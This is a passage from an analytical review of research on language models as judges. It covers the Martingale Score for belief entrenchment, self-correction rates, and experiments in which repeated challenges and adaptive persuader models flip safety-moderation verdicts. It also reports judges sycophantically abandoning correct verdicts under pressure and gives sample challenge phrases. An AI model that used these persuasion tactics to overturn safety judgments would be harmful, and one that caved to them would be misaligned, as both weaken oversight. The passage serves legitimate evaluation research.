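Δb = β₀ + β₁b + ε,

where ε is the part of the change that the line doesn't explain. The Martingale Score M is the fitted slope β₁:

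M = Σ(Δbᵢ − mean Δb)(bᵢ − mean b) / Σ(bᵢ − mean b)².

The table gives an invented example with two judges and four questions.

| Belief before | Judge A after | A's change | Judge B after | B's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.14 | −0.06 | 0.26 | +0.06 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.02 | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | +0.04 | 0.76 | −0.04 |

The mean starting belief is 0.50 and the mean change is zero for both judges. For judge A, the numerator is (−0.3)(−0.06) + (−0.1)(0) + (0.1)(0.02) + (0.3)(0.04) = 0.032. The denominator is 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.20, so M = 0.16. Judge A's positive score indicates entrenchment. Judge B has a score of −0.16 because its beliefs move back towards the middle.

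The slope can mislead when a judge's beliefs all move in the same direction. A judge that adds ten points to every belief breaks the martingale rule but has a slope of zero. If a judge's confidence falls from 60% to 40% on one question and from 80% to 70% on another, the slope is +0.5, even though both changes were decreases.

He and colleagues tested six models on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The table shows the models' scores when they reasoned step by step, alone and without special instructions.

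| Model | Forecasting | r/ChangeMyView | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.002 | +0.067 | +0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.021 | +0.050 | +0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.034 | +0.116 | +0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.076 | +0.121 | +0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +0.035 | +0.142 | +0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.018 | +0.104 | +0.082 |

All these scores differ statistically from zero except GPT-4o's for forecasting. The researchers also told the models either to question their initial views or to argue only for them. Across all three sets of instructions, 51 of 54 scores for solo reasoning were positive, and the averages were 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView and 0.086 for paper review.

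Each score measures a single step of reasoning, so even small scores can compound over several steps. If the slope stays at 0.10 and beliefs move away from 50%, each step makes the distance from 50% a tenth larger. A belief of 60% would become 66% after five steps. With the forecasting average of 0.037, it would become 62%.

Telling models to be critical of their own views barely helped, lowering the average score from 0.075 to 0.072. Telling them to argue only for their initial view raised it to 0.082, a surprisingly small increase. The three negative scores all came from paper review under this second instruction, which I would expect to cause the most entrenchment. The score therefore seems less reliable for paper review than for the other two tasks.

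When each model debated a copy of itself, 13 of the 54 scores were negative, and 12 of those were in forecasting. None of the 13 differed reliably from zero, so they aren't evidence that debate made the models give up their views too easily.

The Martingale Score does predict accuracy in forecasting. He et al. compared its absolute value with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. Setups with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than that, while those near 0.04 did worse. Because the comparison ignores the Martingale Score's sign, it links inaccuracy to predictable movement in either direction, not specifically to entrenchment. The researchers did not establish the same link for paper review, possibly because acceptance decisions are a noisy measure of quality.

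A separate model, usually GPT-4o, supplied the probabilities by reading the reasoning and reporting its own belief after each step. Its ratings agreed well with those of two human evaluators, though on only about 20 problems each. This setup can't distinguish a model that talks itself into a view from one that held the view all along and revealed it gradually, because in both cases the outside reader becomes more confident as the argument unfolds.

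The FlipFlop results would look very different on this measure. Suppose we treat a "yes" verdict as a belief of 1 and a "no" as 0, and a judge reverses a quarter of each when asked whether it is sure. The average change is −0.25 for "yes" verdicts and +0.25 for "no" verdicts, which gives a slope of −0.5. The comparison is rough, because a one-word verdict doesn't show how confident the judge was. But it shows how a model could become more attached to a view while it reasons and then abandon it when somebody questions the result.

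### When a second look helps

Newer studies more often report the two rates separately, which makes comparison easier. The table combines results from *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), which covers 29 open models, and *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which includes commercial models. The percentages are calculated from the papers' published counts and shares.

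| Model | Task | First accuracy | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers fixed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | School maths | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | +25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes-or-no reading questions | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | School maths | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | +6.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | School maths | 92.5% | 2.5% | 27.3% | −0.3 |
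| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Logic formulas | 75.6% | 0% | 73.7% | +17.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0% | 37.9% | 19.6% | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 84.0% | 3.5% | 25.0% | +1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Expert exam, multiple choice | 34.2% | 27.3% | 16.0% | +1.2 |

The two Llama models fixed the same share of their mistakes. The smaller one dropped right answers three and a half times as often but still gained 25.5 points, because it had few right answers to lose. Its first-answer accuracy of 17.4% is very low for school maths, so part of the gain may come from a poor setup for the first answer, as in the writing task that Huang and colleagues re-examined.

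DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They changed few of their correct answers to wrong ones. Phi-4 still lost a little accuracy because it started at 92.5%, which left few wrong answers to correct, although it also ran out of its reasoning allowance on about half of its first attempts.

The Gemini 2.5 Pro result shows that accuracy can rise even when a model abandons right answers at a higher rate than it corrects wrong ones. The model gained 1.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. About two-thirds of its first answers were wrong, so it corrected more answers than it lost despite the lower rate. Some of the right answers it abandoned were probably lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping.

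Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed nearly three-quarters of its mistakes on the logic problems and dropped no right answers, but on the hard reasoning questions it dropped 38% of its right answers. Solving the logic problems means finding true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. This is hard, but checking a proposed set only requires substituting the values. The reasoning task also used a separate critique step, so ease of checking may not explain the whole difference. Within the hard reasoning benchmark, however, Stav and colleagues found that gains tended to be larger on subtasks whose answers were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65).

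Judges often assess answers that are hard to check. When five models reviewed their own solutions to the materials-science problems in *MatSciBench*, which require nearly as much knowledge to check as to solve, they made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In about 70% of the cases where a model dropped a right answer, it had found a problem that didn't exist. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had repeated it in 56% of cases and switched to another wrong answer in 28%.

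If a model can't tell which of its answers are wrong, a second look amounts to answering again. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing revised answers with fresh attempts at the same question. On four-option maths questions, revision was no better than a fresh attempt for four of five models and slightly worse for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the models estimated star ratings from film reviews, revision moved all five models' estimates further from the true rating. Human annotators improved on both tasks under the same procedure. The researchers report a similar pattern for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2.

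Tao and colleagues argue that revision can't reduce a model's uncertainty without outside information. That is too strong as a general rule, because a model may not have worked out everything that follows from the information it already has. The logic formulas are a clear counterexample. Tao and colleagues' explanation fits better where the model has no easy way to check its answer. It also fits a result in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), where Claude detected only 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1%, so it must have fixed many without first recognising that they were wrong. DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three models in that study at 94%, fixed the smallest share of its errors (16.7%), perhaps because the few it made were harder.

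### Missing an error because it is one's own

A model may fail to fix a mistake because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by planting identical errors in two places. In one condition the error appeared in the user's message, and the model replied. In the other it appeared in the model's own answer, which the model then continued. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

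1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

The blind spot is the relative drop in how often a model reaches the right answer when the error is its own instead of the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time after the user's error and 21% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

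This resembles the choice-supportive bias in the advice experiment. But Tsui's design can't isolate the effect of authorship, because the model also gets a new turn to respond when the error is in the user's message. When it continues its own text, it hasn't been asked to review anything.

Planted errors also differ from natural ones, which models often can't spot. Tsui showed models errors that they had made and left uncorrected. Even when these errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They could therefore have caught at least that share in their own work, but didn't. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the necessary knowledge.

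Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and sometimes corrected their own errors more often than the user's. Qwen3-14B, an open model that can run with or without extended reasoning, often had the knowledge it needed to correct its errors. It reached the right answer after errors planted in its own output 11.7% of the time without reasoning and 84.3% with it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error raised the figure without reasoning to 86.8%.

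*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found a less sharp divide between ordinary and reasoning models. All the models tested except DeepSeek R1 lost accuracy when researchers inserted errors into their reasoning. On one maths test, two ordinary models, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, recovered about as well as QwQ 32B Preview, an early reasoning model.

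Corrections that models make while reasoning usually last. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) checked the current answers of Qwen3 and DeepSeek models every 256 tokens (word fragments). When a wrong answer became right, it stayed right at the next four checks in 82–83% of cases.

Models don't always write these repairs down. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in school maths solutions and found that models from the DeepSeek R1 family gave the right final answer in 55–78% of cases while leaving the error in their written reasoning. They corrected it explicitly in less than 6% of cases. A judge's written reasoning is therefore poor evidence of whether it noticed a flaw in its first verdict.

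### Why a bare request can push either way

"Are you sure?" may be evidence that an answer is wrong, even though it adds no facts about the question. People probably ask it more often after a wrong answer than after a right one, and a model trained on human conversations could learn that pattern. Suppose a judge is 80% confident in its verdict, which is odds of 4 to 1, and estimates that people ask twice as often after a wrong answer. Its odds should fall to 2 to 1, or 67%. It should keep its verdict unless it estimates that people ask more than four times as often after a wrong answer.

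In these experiments, the researchers asked models to reconsider right and wrong answers alike, so the request gave no information about whether an answer was right. But this isn't apparent from one conversation, and a model that treats the request as strong evidence of error will drop right answers. An instruction to look for problems also encourages the model to find some. Huang and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for the collapse on common-sense questions, where the wrong options often look relevant and a review prompt may push the model to choose one. Zhang compared five review instructions on the same first answers from 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it least, and stronger encouragement to switch added more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

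Seeing its first answer, however, makes the judge less likely to change it. If seeing the answer raises the judge's confidence from 80% to 90%, the odds go from 4:1 to 9:1, so the hint of error must be more than twice as strong to cause a flip. A written solution strengthens this effect because the model rereads its argument for the old answer. Any mistake in that argument can also mislead the model during its review, as happened with the rolling circle.

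This may explain why the early experiments seemed to disagree. First answers in FlipFlop had a median length of ten words, so the models had little argument to reread, and the next message questioned the answer directly. Tsui's models had their own error in context and were not asked to reconsider it, so they were only pulled towards the old answer. None of these studies varied both the strength of the hint and the amount of visible reasoning, so the explanation remains untested. The models also differed, with GPT-4 and PaLM 2 changing far fewer answers than Claude 2 under the same five challenges.

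## Nine frontier judges under repeated challenge

Most of the experiments so far tested models on questions they had answered themselves, such as maths problems. *Jagged Judges*, a paper by Meta researchers, instead tests models on judging tasks, such as deciding whether a chatbot's reply was safe, and challenges each verdict up to ten times in a row. The paper calls its set of tests the Wiggle Framework and a flip a "wiggle".

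### How the tests work

The nine judges were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.6 Opus, xAI's Grok-4.1 with and without reasoning, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They assessed material from six datasets. WildGuard, AEGIS and HH-RLHF contain chatbot replies, many of them to people trying to get harmful content. ToxiGen contains possibly toxic statements about demographic groups, and MAGE contains texts written by either a person or a model. Paired Prompts contains replies to political prompts, which the judges assessed once for hedging and once for refusal, bringing the number of assessments to seven. Each assessment had two versions, one where the judges chose between two labels and one where they gave a rating from 1 to 5, for a total of 14 tasks.

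Every trial started with a verdict that the judge gave under no pressure, and the researchers compared all later verdicts with that one. A flip is a change of label when there are two labels, or a move of at least two points when the judge gives ratings, so going from 4 to 2 counts but going from 4 to 3 does not.

Four scripted challenges ranged from mild doubt to a false claim that several reviewers disagreed with the judge. A fifth condition mixed these four. In a sixth, another model read the conversation and wrote a new challenge each turn. All but the mild doubt included arguments for the opposite verdict.

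The challenger always opposed the judge's first verdict, whether it was right or wrong, and nobody defended it. This makes the test more like an appeal, or consultancy against that verdict, than a debate, where a second debater can point out flaws in the challenge.

The judges changed only 2–9% of their verdicts without a challenge, so random variation explains little of what follows. The same contrast appears when judges compare two texts. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were stable when asked again but reversed 49% of their decisions when challenged.

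### What the headline figures count

The abstract of *Jagged Judges* gives flip rates of 25–71% for scripted challenges and 62–91% for an adaptive persuader. Each range shows how the average rate for all nine judges varies across tasks, not how the rate varies between judges. The two ranges are also based on different ways of counting flips.

The first range matches only the two-label tasks under the false consensus. Across all tasks and scripted challenges, average flip rates ran from 2.2% to 70.7%. The second range counts a verdict as flipped if any one of three persuader models changed it. The table gives the rates for single conversations, averaged over the six datasets.

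| Challenge | Two labels, turn 1 | Two labels, turn 10 | Ratings, turn 1 | Ratings, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Expert's opinion | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| False consensus | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Mixture of the above | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

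By the tenth turn, a single adaptive persuader had changed more verdicts than the false consensus had, by 11 percentage points for two-label verdicts and 5 for ratings. These gaps are much smaller than the headline ranges suggest. The 62–91% range applies to a user who can try three different persuaders and needs only one to succeed.

The adaptive persuader's advantage came from persistence. Its first message flipped about 20% of verdicts, averaged over the two formats, while the first false consensus flipped about 27%. The false consensus had little effect after about the fourth turn, and about 80% of verdicts survived ten rounds of each milder scripted challenge. The adaptive persuader kept flipping verdicts at every turn until only about half survived. A single-challenge test would have missed most of this effect.

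The choice of borderline items raised some of these rates. When the researchers repeated the two-label WildGuard task on 100 unfiltered items, flips under the scripted conditions fell by 5 to 13 percentage points, to between 12% and 20%. But in this one dataset, at least one adaptive persuader could flip about the same share of verdicts on unfiltered items (70.3%) as on borderline ones (69.7%).

### Why labels flip at once and ratings drift

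The researchers conclude that two-label verdicts tend to flip on the first turn or never, while ratings drift over many turns. The table supports this for judges that were given the same argument repeatedly. Under the counterargument, the expert's opinion and the false consensus, the first-turn flip rate for two-label verdicts was 74–83% of the tenth-turn rate. It was only 52% under mild doubt and 56% under the adaptive persuader, which means many two-label verdicts flipped after the first turn.

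Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers counted flips. If a judge lowers its rating from 4 to 3 on the second turn and from 3 to 2 on the sixth, its rating has shifted gradually, but they count a flip only on the sixth turn. A judge with two labels cannot report a partial shift. If its confidence that a reply is unsafe falls from 90% to 60%, it still answers "unsafe".

The researchers suggest that intermediate scores make gradual movement easier. Choice-supportive bias, which Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma 3 12B, may add to this. After a judge has repeated "unsafe" several times, the transcript contains several copies of that verdict, whereas if a judge lowers its rating by one point on a scale, the lower rating becomes its own latest answer and the next challenge starts from there. Nobody has tested this explanation on these tasks.

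After one round of mild doubt, 0.5% of ratings flipped, compared with 14.0% of two-label verdicts. After ten rounds of false consensus, the two formats flipped at nearly the same rate, so a developer who tried only the first test would overestimate how stable ratings are.

Flips also tended to go in opposite directions in the two formats. On HH-RLHF, 75.8% of two-label flips under the expert's opinion went towards "unsafe", while 8.3% of rating flips went towards the unsafe end. The challenger always argued against the first verdict, so a two-label judge could flip to "unsafe" only if it had first said "safe". The direction of the flips therefore depends partly on how many first verdicts fell on each side. The study doesn't report this, so we can't tell from these percentages whether appeals make a two-label judge stricter and a five-point judge more lenient.

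### Did the judges favour falsehood?

The corrupting shares given earlier (56–63% of flips under the scripted conditions and 70% under the adaptive persuader) come from the five datasets that have reference labels.

If flips were unrelated to the truth, these shares would match the accuracy of the first verdicts on a two-label task. We would need that accuracy to tell whether the judges favoured falsehood, but neither the main text nor the appendices report it (the 60% in an appendix belongs to the invented example).

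The flip rates put limits on the missing first-verdict accuracy. If the 70% corrupting share and the 54.5% flip rate both apply to the two-label tasks with reference labels, about 38% of all verdicts went from right to wrong and 16% from wrong to right. At least 38% of the first verdicts must then have been right and at least 16% wrong, so first-verdict accuracy was between 38% and 84%. The judges dropped right verdicts at a higher rate than wrong ones if that accuracy was below 70%, and at a lower rate if it was above 70%.

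The same figures imply that accuracy fell by about 22 points under the adaptive persuader and by 3 to 11 points under the scripted challenges. These are rough estimates, because the published corrupting shares combine both formats and the flip rates include the dataset without reference labels.

The corrupting share could rise to 70% under the adaptive persuader because it overturns more of the easy verdicts, even if it is no better at arguing for falsehoods. Suppose half of the items are hard, with 50% of first verdicts right, and half are easy, with 80% right. If a scripted challenge flips 30% of hard verdicts and 10% of easy ones, regardless of the truth, 57.5% of its flips overturn correct verdicts. If a persuader flips 60% of both, the share is 65%. The unfiltered WildGuard sample makes this explanation plausible, since scripted challenges worked less well on it than on the borderline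 items, while adaptive persuasion worked equally well on both.

The researchers also tested each of 60 combinations of dataset, answer format and challenge, and found that flips corrected significantly more verdicts than they made wrong in only three. They conclude that challenges lowered accuracy in all the others. That conclusion is too strong, because the other 57 include any combinations where the numbers of corrective and harmful flips did not differ significantly.

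The significance levels also have a problem. One of the three exceptions is the WildGuard rating task with a counterargument, where 61.2% of flips were corrective, and the reported probability of this happening by chance was below 0.1%. But only 3.4% of the 900 verdicts flipped, or about 31, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time. The test must have counted more than just one final flip per item. If it counted every turn of a conversation separately, it would have made the evidence look stronger than it was.

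### Why some judges held firmer than others

The researchers measure each judge's retention, the share of first verdicts it still held after the challenges. The table averages retention over all 14 tasks and six kinds of pressure, and compares it with how often verdicts changed when the researchers repeated an identical query. For the adaptive persuader, a verdict counts as lost if any of the three persuaders changed it, so retention would be higher with a single persuader.

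| Judge | Reasoning | Changed on identical query | Mean retention under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | On | 11.7% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | On | 5.3% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 6.1% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 6.4% | 0.70 |
| Grok-4.1 | Off | 3.1% | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 3.7% | 0.59 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | Off | 1.1% | 0.51 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Off | 2.1% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 | Off | 4.6% | 0.42 |

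The four judges whose verdicts varied most when a question was repeated were also the four most resistant to pressure. Claude 4.6 Opus almost never changed its verdict without pressure, but changed about half of its verdicts under pressure. A developer who checked only whether a judge repeated its answers would have chosen one of the most easily persuaded models.

The three judges with reasoning on had the three highest retention scores. Each model ran at its default setting, so the ranking compares models that could reason before answering with models that could not. It does not show how GPT-5 or Claude 4.6 would perform with reasoning on.

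The two versions of Grok-4.1 come closest to a direct comparison of judges with and without reasoning. The reasoning version kept more verdicts on 12 of the 14 tasks, and on HH-RLHF ratings its retention was 0.83, against 0.48 for the other version. In both exceptions, the judge had to say whether a person or a model wrote a text. Reasoning may help less there because the judge has only style to go on and cannot check its answer.

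Other experiments support the idea that reasoning models hold to their answers more firmly, with exceptions. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged nine reasoning models over eight rounds on factual questions the models had first answered correctly. Accuracy across the rounds averaged 98.9% for GPT-5.1 and 96.3% for GPT-5.2, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o, the non-reasoning baseline. But Claude 4.5 (86.3%) and DeepSeek R1 (89.9%) fell below the baseline. Because the researchers challenged only correct answers, a model that never changed an answer would have scored 100%.

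In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), when models with reasoning on gave in and switched to a wrong answer, their written reasoning still supported the right one about half the time. With reasoning off, this happened in 11–15% of such switches.

High retention is not necessarily good in a judge either. Some of the verdicts that Grok-4.1 Reasoning kept were presumably wrong, and some of the challenges it rejected may have contained good arguments. *Jagged Judges* reports corrupting shares for all the judges together, so we can't tell whether a judge that kept more of its verdicts was better at recognising bad arguments or just less responsive to arguments of any kind. Shapira and colleagues found with factual questions that a model that resists false suggestions may also resist true ones.

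The choice of persuader also mattered, which is relevant to AI debate because a judge may hear arguments from a copy of itself. As a persuader, Claude 4.6 Opus changed 70% of its own verdicts, 62% of Claude 4.6 Sonnet's and 47% of those from other companies' models. Grok-4.1 Reasoning changed only 19% of its own verdicts, compared with 55% of the ordinary Grok-4.1's and 36% of those from other companies' models. These figures depend on both the persuader's skill and how easily the judge changes its verdict. Opus was among the easiest judges to move and Grok-4.1 Reasoning was the hardest, so the pattern doesn't show that Opus could identify its own weak points or that Grok couldn't.

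### Disagreement as a warning sign

Some items produced fragile verdicts whichever judge ruled on them. The researchers looked for a way to identify these items in advance with little computation, and the best predictor was how much the nine judges agreed before any challenge. Verdicts were more likely to flip on an item that split the judges five to four than on one where all nine agreed.

Larger majorities went with fewer flips in all 84 combinations. The rank correlation between majority size and flip rate averaged −0.59 over tasks and challenges, and ranged from −0.86 to almost zero. Repeating an identical query to a single judge predicted flips less well (with a strength of 0.42), as did reversing the order of two opposing arguments (0.37). These simpler tests can still give some warning to a developer who can afford only one judge.

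The likely explanation is that judges disagree about ambiguous items, where a plausible argument can tip the verdict either way. The human labels in WildGuard fit this explanation. Under the false consensus, two-label judges flipped on 26.6% of the items where all three human annotators agreed and 37.0% of those where one dissented. On the disputed items, a judge whose flip the researchers counted as corrupting may have switched between two defensible labels.

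Ambiguity can't explain all the reversals, since more than a quarter of verdicts flipped even on items where the annotators agreed. The researchers did not put people through the same challenges. The annotators labeled each item once, without anybody arguing with them, so we don't know whether human moderators would have held out better.

Agreement predicts that a verdict will be stable, which is different from its being correct. Models often make the same mistakes, so nine matching verdicts are much weaker evidence than nine independent ones. A standard formula converts a panel of k judges into an equivalent number of independent judges,

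n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.391 for a different panel of nine, which makes it worth only 9/4.13, or about 2.2, independent judges. For ten open models, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.206, equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, so up to 15% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. A moderation team that sent only split verdicts to human reviewers would miss these shared mistakes. Appealing to the same judges would also be less likely to correct them, because judges tend to keep verdicts they all agree on.

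## How the form of a challenge changes the result

The Meta researchers always presented their objections as replies to a verdict the judge had just given. An appeal works this way, but the judge of an AI debate normally reads both sides before deciding. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) compared the two arrangements using the same pairs of arguments.

### The same argument as a reply and as a rival

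In one study, eight models answered 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice datasets, covering common sense, logic, medicine and general academic subjects, and wrote out their reasoning. For each model, the researchers then picked questions on which another model had given a different answer and exactly one of the two answers was right. The model's own answer was the right one about half the time.

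In the follow-up condition, the user replied with the other model's full reasoning and asked the model to weigh it against its own earlier analysis. In the side-by-side condition, the model received the question and both arguments in a single message and picked the one it judged more accurate.

Seven of the eight models adopted the other answer more often in the follow-up condition than when the answers were shown side by side, though DeepSeek V3's gap was small enough to be chance. On average, models adopted it 56.1% of the time in the follow-up condition and 43.6% side by side. The rates were 86.0% and 56.5% for Llama 3.3 70B, and 36.2% and 26.5% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o mini was the exception, adopting the other answer less often in the follow-up condition (37.6% against 46.1%).

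The other answer was right in about 52% of the pairs. The models therefore slightly favoured their own answers when both arguments appeared together, and slightly favoured the other answer when the argument for it came as a reply.

This shift reduced accuracy only slightly on average. The published rates imply that the models reached the right answer about 63% of the time in the side-by-side format and 61% of the time after a follow-up. The framing mostly changed which answer they favoured, and had much less effect on their ability to tell good arguments from bad ones. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, falling from 63% to 56%, because it accepted nearly everything the user sent.

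### Wrong reasoning and casual wording

Kim and Khashabi also varied the reply itself. The table gives the average rates at which the models adopted the other answer. The last two columns give the change in accuracy, calculated from these rates, for a model whose first answers are right 50% or 80% of the time.

| How the other answer arrived | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers fixed | Change at 50% | Change at 80% |
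|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, full reasoning | 31.1% | 55.7% | +12 | −14 |
| Reply with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | +11 | −23 |
| Reply with half the reasoning cut | 34.3% | 51.9% | +9 | −17 |
| Reply with the answer only, formal | 16.4% | 31.7% | +8 | −7 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | +11 | −21 |
| One casual point of disagreement | 38.1% | 58.8% | +10 | −19 |
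| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | +9 | −42 |

Adding reasoning to a formal reply made it more persuasive, whether or not the reasoning was sound. With full reasoning for a wrong answer, the models abandoned 45.2% of their right answers, nearly three times as many as when they saw the wrong answer alone. The models also responded to quality. When another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored a sample of the arguments out of 25, successful replies averaged 0.9 points above the original argument and unsuccessful ones averaged 2.6 points below it. But scores in both groups varied by about seven points, so many weaker arguments also succeeded.

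The most effective message, "The answer should be C," gave no reasoning and changed 84.5% of answers. A formal message that also proposed an answer without reasoning changed 24.1%. Kim and Khashabi attribute the difference to casual, assertive wording, but the formal message also includes a request to assess the proposed answer and take the model's own earlier analysis into account. The casual message has no such request, and a model could take it for an instruction to output C. We can't tell how much of the 60-point gap comes from tone.

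The study ranks the formats by subtracting the share of right answers dropped from the share of wrong answers fixed, and calls the 24.6-point difference for side-by-side presentation a net accuracy gain. On a sample split evenly between right and wrong answers, the gain is only half that, about 12 points. The ranking also depends on the even split. For a judge that starts at 80%, every format lowers accuracy, and the formal reply without reasoning does the least damage because it changes the fewest answers. (This assumes that the rates stay the same on easier questions, where models would probably hold firmer.)

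### What this means for AI debate

A debate judge that reads both arguments before ruling is in roughly the side-by-side condition. Flip rates from follow-up experiments, including the nine-judge test, therefore probably overstate how easily an argument would persuade the judge in an ordinary debate. Consultancy is closer to the follow-up condition, since the consultant addresses the judge directly and nobody rebuts the consultant. Any advantage debate shows over consultancy could come partly from this difference in format, even if the second debater says nothing useful.

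Kim and Khashabi's experiment resembles a debate only loosely, because its two arguments never responded to each other and one of them was the judge's own. A debate can also become a series of follow-up challenges if the judge gives a provisional verdict after each round.

These results suggest a simple remedy for appeals, which is to open a new session and present the disagreement as an evaluation. A moderation system could put the original ruling and the objection side by side in a fresh prompt instead of letting the user argue with the judge that made the ruling. At the average rates, the judge would abandon 31% of its right verdicts instead of 45%, but it would also fix only 56% of its wrong ones instead of 66%. GPT-4o mini's results show that developers would need to test this on the judge they use.

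### Unsettled without being led

A judge that flips after hearing an argument for the other side may have followed the argument, or the challenge may only have made its verdict less stable. When there are only two possible answers and the challenger always argues against the verdict, these effects look identical, because every flip is to the answer the challenger argued for. Dutta and Moharir separated them by running a second version of their experiment, in which the challenger argued for an answer chosen without regard to the verdict.

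GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each judged which reply was better in 100 pairs of chatbot replies. They changed 2 of 200 verdicts when the researchers repeated the prompt and none when neutrally asked to reconsider. The challenges expressed doubt, cited experts who disagreed, or presented evidence for a particular reply. The 49% reversal rate given earlier comes from the first version, in which the challenge always favoured the reply the judge had rejected. The rate was 74% when the challenge cited experts.

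In the second version, the challenge favoured the judge's own choice about half the time. Verdicts still changed in 19.4% of cases, but the share matching the favoured reply fell by 1.8 points compared with neutral reconsideration. That share would have risen by about 19 points if the judges had been following the challenge. The two observed figures imply that about 9% of verdicts moved to the favoured reply and 11% moved away from it, so the judges abandoned their verdicts about as often when the challenge supported them as when it opposed them.

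One possible reason is that the judges reacted to messages that sounded like disagreement, even when those messages named the judge's own choice. An average near zero could also come from opposite effects cancelling out, if one type of challenge moves verdicts toward the choice it names and another moves them away from it.

The results of the two versions are not fully consistent. The challenge opposed the verdict in every case in the first version and in about half of the cases in the second. If the opposed verdicts in the second version had flipped at the first version's rate of 49%, about 24% of all verdicts in that version would have moved to the favoured reply, but only 9% did. Something besides the choice of target must have differed between the two runs, so the 19.4% and 49% figures can't both describe how these judges respond to the same opposition.

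A party that sees the verdict before deciding whether to object can exploit an unstable judge, even one that nobody can steer. Only the loser objects, so every flip helps the person objecting. In a debate where both sides speak before the verdict, the same instability would be random error that favours neither debater, though it would still pull the judge's accuracy towards 50%.

Dutta and Moharir describe 64% of the flips in the first version as harmful, because the judges moved away from the reply that human raters preferred. Most flips went in this direction because the judges had initially agreed with the raters on 68% of these items. They were slightly less likely to drop a verdict that matched the human preference (45%) than one that didn't (54%).

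The rate of flips also depended on the order of the challenges. In a sequence of three challenges in the second version, 10.2% of verdicts differed from the original after the expression of doubt, 39.0% after the appeal to experts and 18.6% after the evidence. More than half of the verdicts that were reversed after the second challenge had therefore returned to the original by the end. In the nine-judge test, by contrast, flips kept accumulating under an adaptive persuader. If the experiment had stopped after the appeal to experts, the measured flip rate would have been about twice as high.

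The robustness score is 1 minus the average of the flip rate and any positive movement towards the favoured reply. The judges scored 0.51 in the first version and 0.90 in the second. A judge that ignored every objection would score a perfect 1, so the score rewards entrenchment.

### Judging a speaker instead of a statement

The wording of the question can also shift a judge's leaning before anyone objects. Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025), in *From Fact to Judgment*, took 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and presented each answer in two ways. In one, the model decided whether a statement was correct. In the other, the model read a dialogue in which Speaker 1 asked the question and Speaker 2 answered it, then decided whether Speaker 2 was correct.

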